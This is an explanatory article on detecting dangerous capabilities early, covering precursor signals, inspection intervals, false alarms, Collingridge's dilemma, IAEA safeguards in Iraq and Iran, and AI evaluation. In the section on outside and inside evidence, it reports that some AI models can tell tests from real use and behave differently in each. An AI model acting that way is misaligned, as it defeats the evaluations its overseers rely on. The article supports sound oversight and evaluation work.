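# Early detection of hazardous capabilities before harm occurs in technology governance

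## What it means to detect a dangerous capability early

In technology governance, early detection of hazardous capabilities means finding out that someone is gaining the means to do serious harm, or that a product or machine already has them, while there is still time to act. Nuclear inspectors do this when they account for a country's plutonium, drug regulators when they read the results of animal tests, and AI developers when they test a new model's hacking skill before release. These fields have little in common technically, but in each, some of the steps leading to the capability are visible, and the people watching for it have limited time and may miss a real danger or raise a false alarm.

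### Capability, hazard and harm

A hazardous capability is an ability of a state, group, machine or product that makes serious harm feasible, whether or not anyone has used it. Harm is the injury itself, and a hazard is the capability together with the circumstances that could turn it into harm. If two laboratories are equally able to grow a lethal virus, the one with poor locks and a resentful employee is the greater hazard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems. Testers separately assess what a system can do and its "propensity" to do it to judge how likely harm is. Early detection aims mainly at the capability, because evidence of intent or use tends to arrive late, if at all.

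*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide by Carter Musheno from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Many impressive skills do not meet this standard. Musheno compares the path to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified actor could feasibly cause a specified harm, and the ladder is whatever the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials or staff. A state with a civilian nuclear industry starts many rungs up, while a novice can get an explanation of uranium enrichment from a chatbot but still lack centrifuges and fissile material. The height of the gate represents only difficulty, so a harm that is easy to cause can still be terrible.

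Detecting a dangerous capability early means looking for precursors, which are observable events or lesser abilities expected to come before the capability itself or before an accident. A threshold is a level, fixed in advance, that triggers a planned response. It should be far enough below the hazardous level to leave time to respond. AI companies have adopted such thresholds for their models' ability to help with biological weapons.

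Early detection can fail if the precursor is badly chosen. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, gave an example from the American space shuttle, which relied on tiles to survive the heat of re-entry. She and her student Paul Fischbeck studied the first 33 flights and learned that maintenance crews had found a few tiles that were very poorly glued but could still pass the standard pull test. Using weak bonds as their precursor, they estimated the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought this was too high and had a contractor redo the analysis. The contractor instead counted tiles that had come off in flight, of which there had been one in 68 flights, and estimated the risk at 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate went back to about 1 in 1,000. Weak bonds were the better precursor because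 they appear before tiles come off and are more common, which gives analysts more data.

The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after debris hit its wing. The accident does not quite vindicate the 1990 study, which had mostly left out the part of the wing that the debris seems to have struck first. Precursors generally look more telling in hindsight. Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster* notes that tyres had burst and pierced the fuel tanks on five flights before the Concorde crash of 2000, which looks damning now. But Paté-Cornell observes that people act on far more signals than there are accidents, and that hardly anyone hears about the cases that went well. Nobody can therefore estimate from disasters alone how often a given sign leads to nothing.

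### The time condition

Lead time is the time between the first usable warning and the moment harm becomes feasible. For the warning to be of use, it has to satisfy a simple condition:

lead time > interval between checks + time to analyse + time to respond

Suppose that assessors check every 3 months, take 1 month to interpret a result, and then need 4 months to put protections in place. A sign that appears just after one check can go unseen for almost 3 months, so to guarantee a timely response, the first sign must appear at least 8 months (3 + 1 + 4) before harm becomes feasible. If signs appear at random times and the first one comes only 7 months before harm becomes feasible, the response arrives in time when the wait for the next check is 2 months or less, which happens in two cases out of three. If the first sign comes only 5 months before, the response almost never arrives in time.

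More frequent checks help up to a point. Monthly checks reduce the requirement to 6 months and continuous monitoring reduces it to 5, but only faster analysis or a faster response can reduce it further. Preparing protections in advance, so that they take 1 month to switch on instead of 4, saves as much time as eliminating the interval between checks.

Nuclear inspectors set their deadlines by similar reasoning, and maintenance engineers have turned it into a formula. Gary West, writing for Reliabilityweb, describes the usual rule: inspect at half the time that passes between the first detectable sign of a fault and the failure. For faults that could kill someone this may be too seldom, because an inspector can look straight at the sign and miss it. The US Naval Air Systems Command therefore calculates how many inspections, *n*, have to fit into the warning period:

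*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(1 − θ)

Here θ is the chance that a single check finds a problem that is present, and *P* is the highest chance the owner will accept that every check misses it. West's example is a structure held together by 12 bolts, which could collapse two years after the first bolt starts to loosen. With θ at 0.9 and *P* at 0.00001, the number of checks needed in that time, *n*, is 5, so the bolts need inspecting every 0.4 years rather than once a year, as the half-interval rule would require.

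The same formula lengthens the 8-month example. If each quarterly check has a 90% chance of finding the sign and the assessors accept a 1% chance of missing it, they need two checks before the analysis begins, which raises the requirement to 3 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 11 months. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that missing the sign once doesn't make missing it again more likely. Inspectors who missed a laboratory because they visited the wrong building will miss it again next quarter if they return to the same building.

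West also says that one condition for a sensible inspection schedule is a reasonably consistent warning period. The warning period for bolts is mostly consistent, but a weapons programme may speed up when its leaders fear discovery, and an AI model may gain several abilities in a single round of training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer on this point. The company had committed to testing more often if progress outran its "safety buffer", which it did not define, and to testing again when a model showed meaningful new capabilities. A jump in capability may already be too large for the protections by the time anyone notices it, so it is safer to test on a fixed and frequent schedule, which does not depend on someone noticing first.

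People cause some of the delay. Paté-Cornell suggests asking who hears of a signal, who can stop it from travelling further, and how soon it reaches someone with the power to decide. The analyst who first sees the signal must also choose between warning now on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence, which uses up time that the response will need. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice mathematically.

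### Missed detections and false alarms

When evidence is thin, a check can miss a hazardous capability or raise a false alarm by warning of one that is absent. If 20 of 1,000 research programmes are dangerous, a check that finds 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will miss 2 dangerous programmes and raise 49 false alarms.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
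| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real. The share is low because harmless programmes far outnumber dangerous ones, not because the check is bad. Even a small percentage of the harmless programmes produces more alarms than nearly all of the dangerous ones. If only 2 of the 1,000 programmes were dangerous, fewer than 4% of the check's alarms would be real.

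The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the tradeoff between false alarms and missed detections when American government laboratories screen their staff for spies. It used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a lie detector more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. At a sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail the test, 8 of them spies. With a higher threshold for failing, only 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The council concluded that if agencies used the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation. Doctors who screen for rare diseases can often follow up with a second, more accurate test, but no such test existed for the polygraph.

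A second check, where one exists, can make the alarms much more reliable. Suppose investigators put the 67 flagged programmes through another check with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first. About 16 real alarms and 2 or 3 false ones would remain, so about 87% would be real. The second check would also miss about two more programmes, bringing the total missed to about four, and the time it takes would shorten the lead time.

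Whether 27% is good enough depends on the cost of acting, *C*, and the loss that acting would prevent, *L*. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply a rule from weather forecasting, which is to act when the probability of the event is greater than *C*/*L*. For Aesop's villagers, they estimate a cost of $60 (six people losing an hour at $10 each) and a loss of $600 (three sheep worth $200 apiece), so *C*/*L* is 0.1. The boy should therefore have cried wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeded 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his cries might then have been false. By the same rule, a 27% alarm justifies any response that costs less than 27% of the loss it would avert.

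People stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. When Roulston and Smith assumed that compliance falls as false alarms become more common, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning that calls for a cheap response rose from near zero to about 58%, close to the 60% that British forecasters used for early warnings of severe weather. That result assumes that high-probability forecasts are as common as low ones. For rare events and a public with little tolerance for false alarms, raising the threshold cut expected costs by less than 5%, which makes it a weak remedy for most of the dangers that matter in technology governance. A higher threshold also leaves less time to respond. In *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, Paté-Cornell (1986) treated the rate of false alerts and the length of the lead time as a single trade-off. She later gave the example of a smoke alarm,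 which people switch off if it is too sensitive but which sounds only after the fire has spread if it is not sensitive enough.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and found four that were false alarms: the US swine flu response of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that there was no danger. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. These findings suggest that people call alarms false too soon, but they don't show what share of all alarms are false, because the sample included only cases that critics had complained about. False alarms can still be harmful; the swine flu response led to some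 deaths.

### Outside and inside

People use "outside" and "inside" to describe either whether an assessor is independent of the organisation or what evidence the assessor uses. It is clearest to use the terms only for evidence. An outside assessment judges danger from what anyone could observe or test externally, while an inside assessment uses access to records, staff, sites, the development process or a system's internal workings. A foreign inspector who reads a plant's logbooks is independent but makes an inside assessment, whereas an employee who only types questions into the company's finished product is using outside evidence.

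| Position and evidence | Tends to see | Tends to miss | May have reason to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, observed behaviour | Patterns across many users or sites | Work that leaves no outward trace | Secret sources, or how weak the evidence is |
| Independent, records and workings | Gaps between claims and practice | Whatever the hosts hold back, and later changes | Findings that could cost access or fees |
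| In-house, observed behaviour | Faults in unreleased versions | Uses the designers never imagined | Bad results shortly before a launch |
| In-house, records and workings | Near misses and the earliest signs | Risks that colleagues have come to regard as normal | Anything that threatens the programme or a career |

Outsiders sometimes notice a hazard before the manufacturers do. In the late 1990s, Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers were blowing out at a surprising rate, and the insurer State Farm picked up the first signals in 1998, as Paté-Cornell recounts. Ford's warranty covered the car and Firestone's covered the tyres, so the data was split between the two companies. Roughly 150 people had died before Ford reacted.

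Outside evidence also has limits, which are severe where the work is secret or technical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most independent assessments of AI rely on public information, which rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Observed behaviour can also mislead. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some AI models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each.

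Giving outsiders access solves part of this problem but creates others. Brundage and colleagues distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", but they also find that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They propose four levels of assurance. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Even an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

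In-house staff with full access should know the most, and often do. Their managers may still dislike their findings. NASA, for example, already had the report on weakly glued tiles when it asked a contractor to redo the analysis. Staff may also keep what they know to themselves, but removing their reason for hiding it can encourage them to share it. Paté-Cornell describes an Australian scheme in which anaesthetists report problems with absolute anonymity after an operation. The scheme gave researchers enough data to estimate how often various mishaps begin, although they assumed that only 10 or 20% of most kinds of problem reached the database.

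### Collingridge's dilemma

Early detection helps only if someone can still change course when the warning comes. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that this condition tends to fail. While a technology is young, people can steer it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design or use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

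Both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's harmful effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life, which also makes it hard to alter. For the time condition, this means that the response takes longest when the evidence is best.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve this. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. Genus and Stirling list ways to do this, including keeping several technical options open and being wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs or specialised infrastructure.

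Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that reversibility costs money and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. But if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring for it. Advice to choose the most correctable option is then useless just when it is meant to apply. Croy's more modest proposal is to keep some correctable options among those under development and to accept that foresight comes in degrees. For example, people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the petrol car in 1908.

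Hazardous capabilities mostly fall in that middle ground. Collingridge was concerned with diffuse social consequences that nobody could name beforehand, whereas a gate in Musheno's sense has a named outcome and a named actor, and the uncertainty is about whether and when the actor will reach that outcome. This makes it possible to act before a technology has spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments base security measures on capabilities AI systems have demonstrated, without waiting for widespread use, because being caught unprepared is much worse than building the means of testing too early. The paper is applying the villagers' rule, but it gives no figures for *C* and *L*.

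Reversibility affects both calculations. A response that is easy to undo has a low *C*, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it, and one that is quick to put in place needs less lead time. Irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous method or releasing an organism that spreads, have neither advantage, so the check has to come first.

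## Nuclear safeguards from Iraq to Iran

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA, founded in 1957, does most of this work under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970 and requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on its nuclear material. Inspectors are meant to notice if a country starts using its civilian nuclear industry to make a bomb.

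Under the 1972 model agreement, the aim of safeguards is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) explain in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that "purposes unknown" means the IAEA does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb, which would usually be impossible. If a country cannot reasonably explain where the material went, and it could plausibly have gone into a weapon, the IAEA can report the case.

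### Putting numbers on timely detection

The agreement did not define "timely" or "significant". An advisory group of technical experts proposed figures in 1977, after several years of work (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The group decided that it needed numbers for the amount of material, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the probability of detecting the loss and the probability of a false alarm.

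A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that a country could make one nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs depend on. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The figures for less dangerous material are larger, such as 10 tonnes for natural uranium, which is less than 1% uranium-235.

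Conversion time is how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's inspection goal, called the timeliness detection goal, is the longest time the agency aims to allow between a diversion and its discovery. This goal determines how often inspectors visit.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Inspection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
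| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused fuel or other compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are based on the pessimistic assumption that the country already has every secret facility it needs, has rehearsed the work with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the other parts of the weapon. Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found the shortest estimate reasonable after comparing it with the record of 1945. The Los Alamos laboratory must have finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb within about nine days of receiving the metal.

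### Accounts, seals, cameras and swabs

Material accounting resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The IAEA and the country divide each plant into one or more areas, and the operator records everything that enters or leaves. At intervals the operator also measures what is actually there. The difference between the books and the shelves is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

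Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg, so if the stocktaking finds 517 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for. Inspectors check the operator's figures by weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending samples to laboratories. They also compare the sending and receiving plants' reports of each shipment, and guard against anyone borrowing material from one plant to hide a shortage at another.

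A small discrepancy proves little, because no measurement is exact and even a small percentage error at a large plant can amount to a lot of plutonium. Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel at 0.5 to 1% of the plutonium processed. A plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, of which about 1% is plutonium, processes some 800 kg of plutonium, so it would typically fail to account for 4 to 8 kg, or up to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger. Carlson and colleagues also say that accounting alone could not reveal the loss of one significant quantity over a year at the largest plants. The IAEA could treat smaller discrepancies as suspicious, but it would then falsely accuse honest operators more often, the same trade-off that the polygraph examiners faced.

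Stocktaking is also slow. It can expose a country that removes a little material at a time over a year, but one that takes everything in one night could be finished long before the next inventory. Seals and cameras help. An intact seal on a container is evidence that nobody has opened it since the last visit, and a camera above a reactor records whether anyone has lifted the cover that blocks access to the fuel. Inspectors can then rely on their earlier measurements without repeating them all. Some instruments send their data to the IAEA remotely, so the agency can check what they monitor more often.

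In the mid-1990s the IAEA added environmental sampling. Inspectors swab surfaces inside a plant, and laboratories analyse the particles collected. Enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235, almost inevitably shed particles, so the swabs can show that a plant declared for low-enriched uranium has made highly enriched uranium. Cochran quotes the safeguards specialist Marvin Miller, who thought this had dramatically improved detection. But when Cochran wrote, inspectors still could not tell whether a plant had made more low-enriched uranium than its operator declared.

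### Cochran's critique

Cochran objected that the IAEA's inspection goals are too long to catch a diversion and that even the conversion times are too short to stop one. A country could convert metal in 7 to 10 days, but the IAEA's goal is a month. In the other categories, the goal is at or beyond the top of the estimated range of conversion times, and Cochran argued that it should be at the bottom.

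The metal case fails the time condition badly. If inspectors come every 30 days and a country diverts metal on a random day, they arrive within 10 days a third of the time, and within 7 days less than a quarter of the time. Even then, they would have to notice the loss on arrival and would have almost no time to analyse it or respond. But a government that had planned the diversion would start as soon as the inspectors left, so if they kept a regular schedule they would always return too late. According to Cochran, inspectors visit less often than the goals require because the IAEA is short of money and its members resist more inspections.

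More frequent visits would not solve the problem. Even continuous monitoring would leave only 7 to 10 days between the alarm and the finished parts. Cochran points out that this is too little time for IAEA staff to prepare a report for the agency's Board of Governors, the group of member states that decides such matters, and for the board to pass it to the United Nations Security Council, and diplomatic pressure would come only after that.

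Cochran therefore argued that countries without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in any form that they could convert for use in a bomb within weeks, and should not operate enrichment plants or plants that extract plutonium. Building such a plant would itself be a violation, and inspectors would have much longer to find it. But these plants also make fuel for power stations, so a ban would take something valuable from many countries that have no interest in a bomb. Under the model agreement, the IAEA must also avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development.

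The IAEA answers that the figures are planning guides. By Cochran's own account, the advisory group called them provisional guidelines for scheduling inspections and evaluating how well the IAEA had carried them out, and the IAEA accepted them as such, not as requirements. They also describe the worst case, in which a country has everything else ready. The IAEA accepts longer detection times once it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Such a country would first have to build secret facilities, which takes time and gives inspectors something to find. Safeguards are also meant to deter, and a government that expects exposure within a month may never start. The leaders who first proposed safeguards, in 1945, warned that no such system could by itself stop "a nation bent on aggression".

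This is a fair defence of the numbers, but it depends heavily on judging whether a country has hidden plants, which the IAEA had no real means of doing until 1991. A one-month goal is much too long for a country that has them, though tolerable otherwise.

### The undeclared programme in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimated that these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraq developed much of a secret nuclear weapons programme in undeclared buildings on the same site, and the programme went undetected for a decade, according to Baute (2004), in *Timeline IRAQ*. Thorne had led one of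 the inspections after the 1991 war, and Baute later headed the IAEA's Iraq office.

The IAEA had considered this danger beforehand. According to Carlson and colleagues, the system's early planners expected a secret programme to take material from declared plants or pass material through them, which would leave a trace in the accounts. They knew that a country might keep its secret programme entirely separate, but they believed that inspectors would then have nothing to observe. They also thought that no government would accept an international police force "roaming around in sovereign States". They assumed that any country whose intelligence service discovered a hidden programme would tell the IAEA.

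IAEA safeguards failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which had no obvious links to the declared plants. The IAEA had the right to request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it did not know which site to name. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, and some governments knew a little more, but the IAEA received edited versions of their intelligence only after the Gulf War.

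That war began for another reason, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear capabilities and gave the IAEA broad powers to inspect them. A team of 35 arrived in May 1991 and soon located most of the material that had been under safeguards, and the accounts had been accurate for the material they covered. Iraqi staff showed the team the farmland where they had buried used reactor fuel to protect it from the bombing.

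The rest of Tuwaitha was harder to assess. Somebody had stripped the suspect buildings of equipment, wrecked some of them further after the air raids and scattered debris from elsewhere to cover the traces. At a second site, Tarmiya, the team noticed an enormous electricity supply and a large number of identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said the site made transformers, which did not explain the power supply or the cabinets.

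Outside evidence filled gaps in the inspectors' findings. Reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis had dug up large disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha as soon as the team left. Information also surfaced about a programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets. American experts who had worked on this method during the Second World War studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and helped establish that the discs were magnets for the enrichment machines.

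The United States had abandoned electromagnetic enrichment decades earlier, and some people still called it obsolete after its discovery in Iraq. One of the inspectors' first aims had been to trace a suspected programme using centrifuges, which are more modern. Iraq had one, but a search for centrifuges alone would have missed the electromagnetic plant. Thorne's advice was to "keep an open mind and not discount any possibility", since cost matters little to a government that wants a bomb.

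In late June, the second team went looking for the magnets. Guards turned the team away from a military camp, and when they let it in three days later, the equipment was gone. Three days after that, the inspectors arrived unannounced at the gates of a different camp. While the guards argued with them, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

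On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and almost 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, or about 40 significant quantities. In September a later team found documents in central Baghdad that described work on the weapon itself, and Iraqi authorities kept the inspectors in a car park for days because the inspectors refused to hand the documents over. In 1995, after a senior official defected, Iraq gave details of an attempt to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel. That part of the programme did involve material under safeguards, but inspections took place only twice a year, so the material could have been missing for almost six months before anyone noticed.

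### The Additional Protocol

After 1991 the IAEA had to check whether a country's declarations were complete, as well as whether they were correct, which it had checked before. Carlson and colleagues describe the reform it began in 1993, which separated measures it could take at once from those that needed new legal powers. Under its existing powers, it could analyse a wider range of information about each country, demand plant designs earlier, take environmental samples at declared plants and arrive unannounced.

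The new powers came in the Additional Protocol, a model for supplementary agreements that the board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including its nuclear plans and its manufacture and trade of related equipment, and must admit inspectors to nuclear-related places beyond the declared plants. The IAEA will not conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use unless the country has a protocol in force. The agency has since begun to work out each country's plausible routes to a weapon and plan its inspections around them, instead of applying the same routine everywhere.

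Baute argued that if inspectors had had this authority in 1991, Iraq could not have carried on most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. The claim is convincing for Tuwaitha, because inspectors already visited the site twice a year and could have asked to see the building next door. It is weaker for remote sites, where they would still have needed a reason to go. Baute thought they could have found one by combining a fuller declaration with open sources and information from other governments, but governments had volunteered little before the war. The protocol also does not bind a country that refuses to sign it. By 2020, 54 of the 63 countries with full safeguards agreements and nuclear facilities had brought one into force.

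While the reform was under way, the IAEA found evidence of undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. In February 1993 it requested a special inspection of what appeared to be waste stores. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance. Nearly ten years later, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and by 2005 it had declared that it possessed nuclear weapons. The inspectors had warned governments years earlier, in time to act, but governments failed to prevent this outcome.

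The opposite error followed in Iraq. Inspectors left in December 1998, ahead of American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years. The IAEA bought satellite images and reviewed Iraq's import contracts, but these were far from enough to establish what was happening there. By 2002, as Baute describes it, people were accepting the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence without question. Inspectors returned that November and made 247 inspections at 147 sites. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and needed more time to finish. The United States and its allies invaded the same month.

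Baute had an interest in showing that the inspectors had been right. The best support for that conclusion comes from David Kay, who had led the team that chased the convoy in 1991 and ran the American search for weapons after the invasion. "We were all wrong," Kay said of the pre-war estimates. Governments with no inspectors in the country had believed in a programme that no longer existed. Inspectors had missed that programme earlier, when it was real and they had access to a quarter of a site.

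### Iran since June 2025

In Iran the IAEA has lost sight of material that it used to measure. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the IAEA puts Iran's stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, so at 60% enrichment one significant quantity is

25 kg / 0.6 ≈ 42 kg of uranium

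and the whole stock is about 10.6 significant quantities. This fits a warning from Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, that the material could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Grossi added that this did not mean that Iran had one. The uranium is a short technical step from the 90% that counts as weapons grade.

The figure is also old. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that it is an estimate for 13 June 2025, and that the IAEA cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, in a 12-day campaign that the United States joined. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Inspectors have continued to visit the nuclear power station at Bushehr, most recently in September 2026, but it runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%. The IAEA's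 guidelines call for monthly verification of material like the missing stock, but the estimate was 17 months old when the agency sent its latest report to member states on 13 November 2026.

The same report discussed an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025 and that the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started first. The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location, its condition or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, where Grossi thinks a significant amount of the highly enriched uranium is also stored. If both are right, Iran may have its most sensitive material and a means of enriching it further in the same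 place. But a senior diplomat told Reuters the plant's whereabouts remained unknown, and the tunnels were among the targets of the bombing.

Iran gives several reasons for refusing access. Its ambassador has called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Iran has also told the IAEA that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United States and Israel struck those facilities again in a war that began in February 2026. Iran has asked for guarantees that information from inspections will stay confidential, and has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board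 meeting on 19 November.

The refusal is poor evidence of what Iran is doing. A government secretly making a weapon would keep inspectors out, but so would one that feared their findings might guide the next air strike. The gap in the Iraqi inspections is a reason not to assume the worst, but a mistaken assumption that all is well would be much more dangerous in Iran than in Iraq. By early 1994 the IAEA had left Iraq with no material it could use in a weapon, whereas Iran had about ten significant quantities at the last estimate.

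The bombing was a response to Iran's growing capability. It destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that the IAEA knew about, but it also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. Inspectors can no longer check how much of the stock survived or what Iran can still do with it, and whether the strikes gained time overall depends on both.

Diplomacy has been as slow as Cochran feared. The IAEA board voted on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The vote came almost 15 months after inspectors lost access, while the IAEA estimates the conversion time for highly enriched uranium outside used fuel at days to weeks. Sources disagree about when the board first found Iran in non-compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board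 passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* dates the finding to 12 June 2025, the day Iran declared the Isfahan plant, while the Arms Control Association places it a year later.

The Security Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any measure. When the IAEA's board reported Iran in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. The IAEA's procedure is the same today, but it depends on the major powers agreeing on how to respond to a warning.

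### The nuclear model for AI

Several leaders of AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have proposed an international agency for AI modeled on the IAEA (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025). In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn reject the idea because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium, and gains strategic value by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

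The lack of a controllable ingredient is the most serious difficulty for early detection. Material accounting works because anyone who takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves the store 8 kg short. A trained AI model is software, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and an inspector who counted the models on a company's computers would find nothing missing.

Supporters of the nuclear model would count computer chips instead. The most advanced chips come mainly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers already move restricted chips to China on a large scale, that Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and that better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same hardware. The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its planning figure since the 1970s, but the number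 of chips needed for a given dangerous ability would fall as algorithms improved, and regulators would have to keep lowering their threshold. Chip counts could still help locate the largest developers, but they would become less useful each year for identifying who else had caught up.

The argument from gradual value is less damaging. AI improves gradually, but a particular actor can still become able to cause a particular harm at some point, and testers can set a threshold below that point. Nuclear capability also grows gradually before the first bomb, which is why the IAEA worries more about a stock of uranium enriched to 60% than one enriched to 4.5%. Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could give its creator a lasting, all-or-nothing advantage, though they consider the concept unproven.

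AI has many uses, most of them harmless, so an agency that inspected all AI work would spend its time on false alarms. Nuclear safeguards also cover a mostly peaceful industry, but inspectors can concentrate on a few kinds of material and plant. An AI agency would need a similarly short list, such as the most capable models and the largest computing centres, and would have to accept that it might miss dangerous work elsewhere.

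Horowitz and Kahn mainly criticize attempts to stop AI from spreading. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", and a cartel needs something scarce to withhold. Inspection can be useful even when nothing scarce can be withheld. An AI agency could still decide in advance which capabilities require action, estimate how quickly harm could follow, and set the interval between tests accordingly. It could also insist on searching for undeclared models. If it tested only the models companies chose to present, it would be as limited as the inspectors at Tuwaitha were before 1991.

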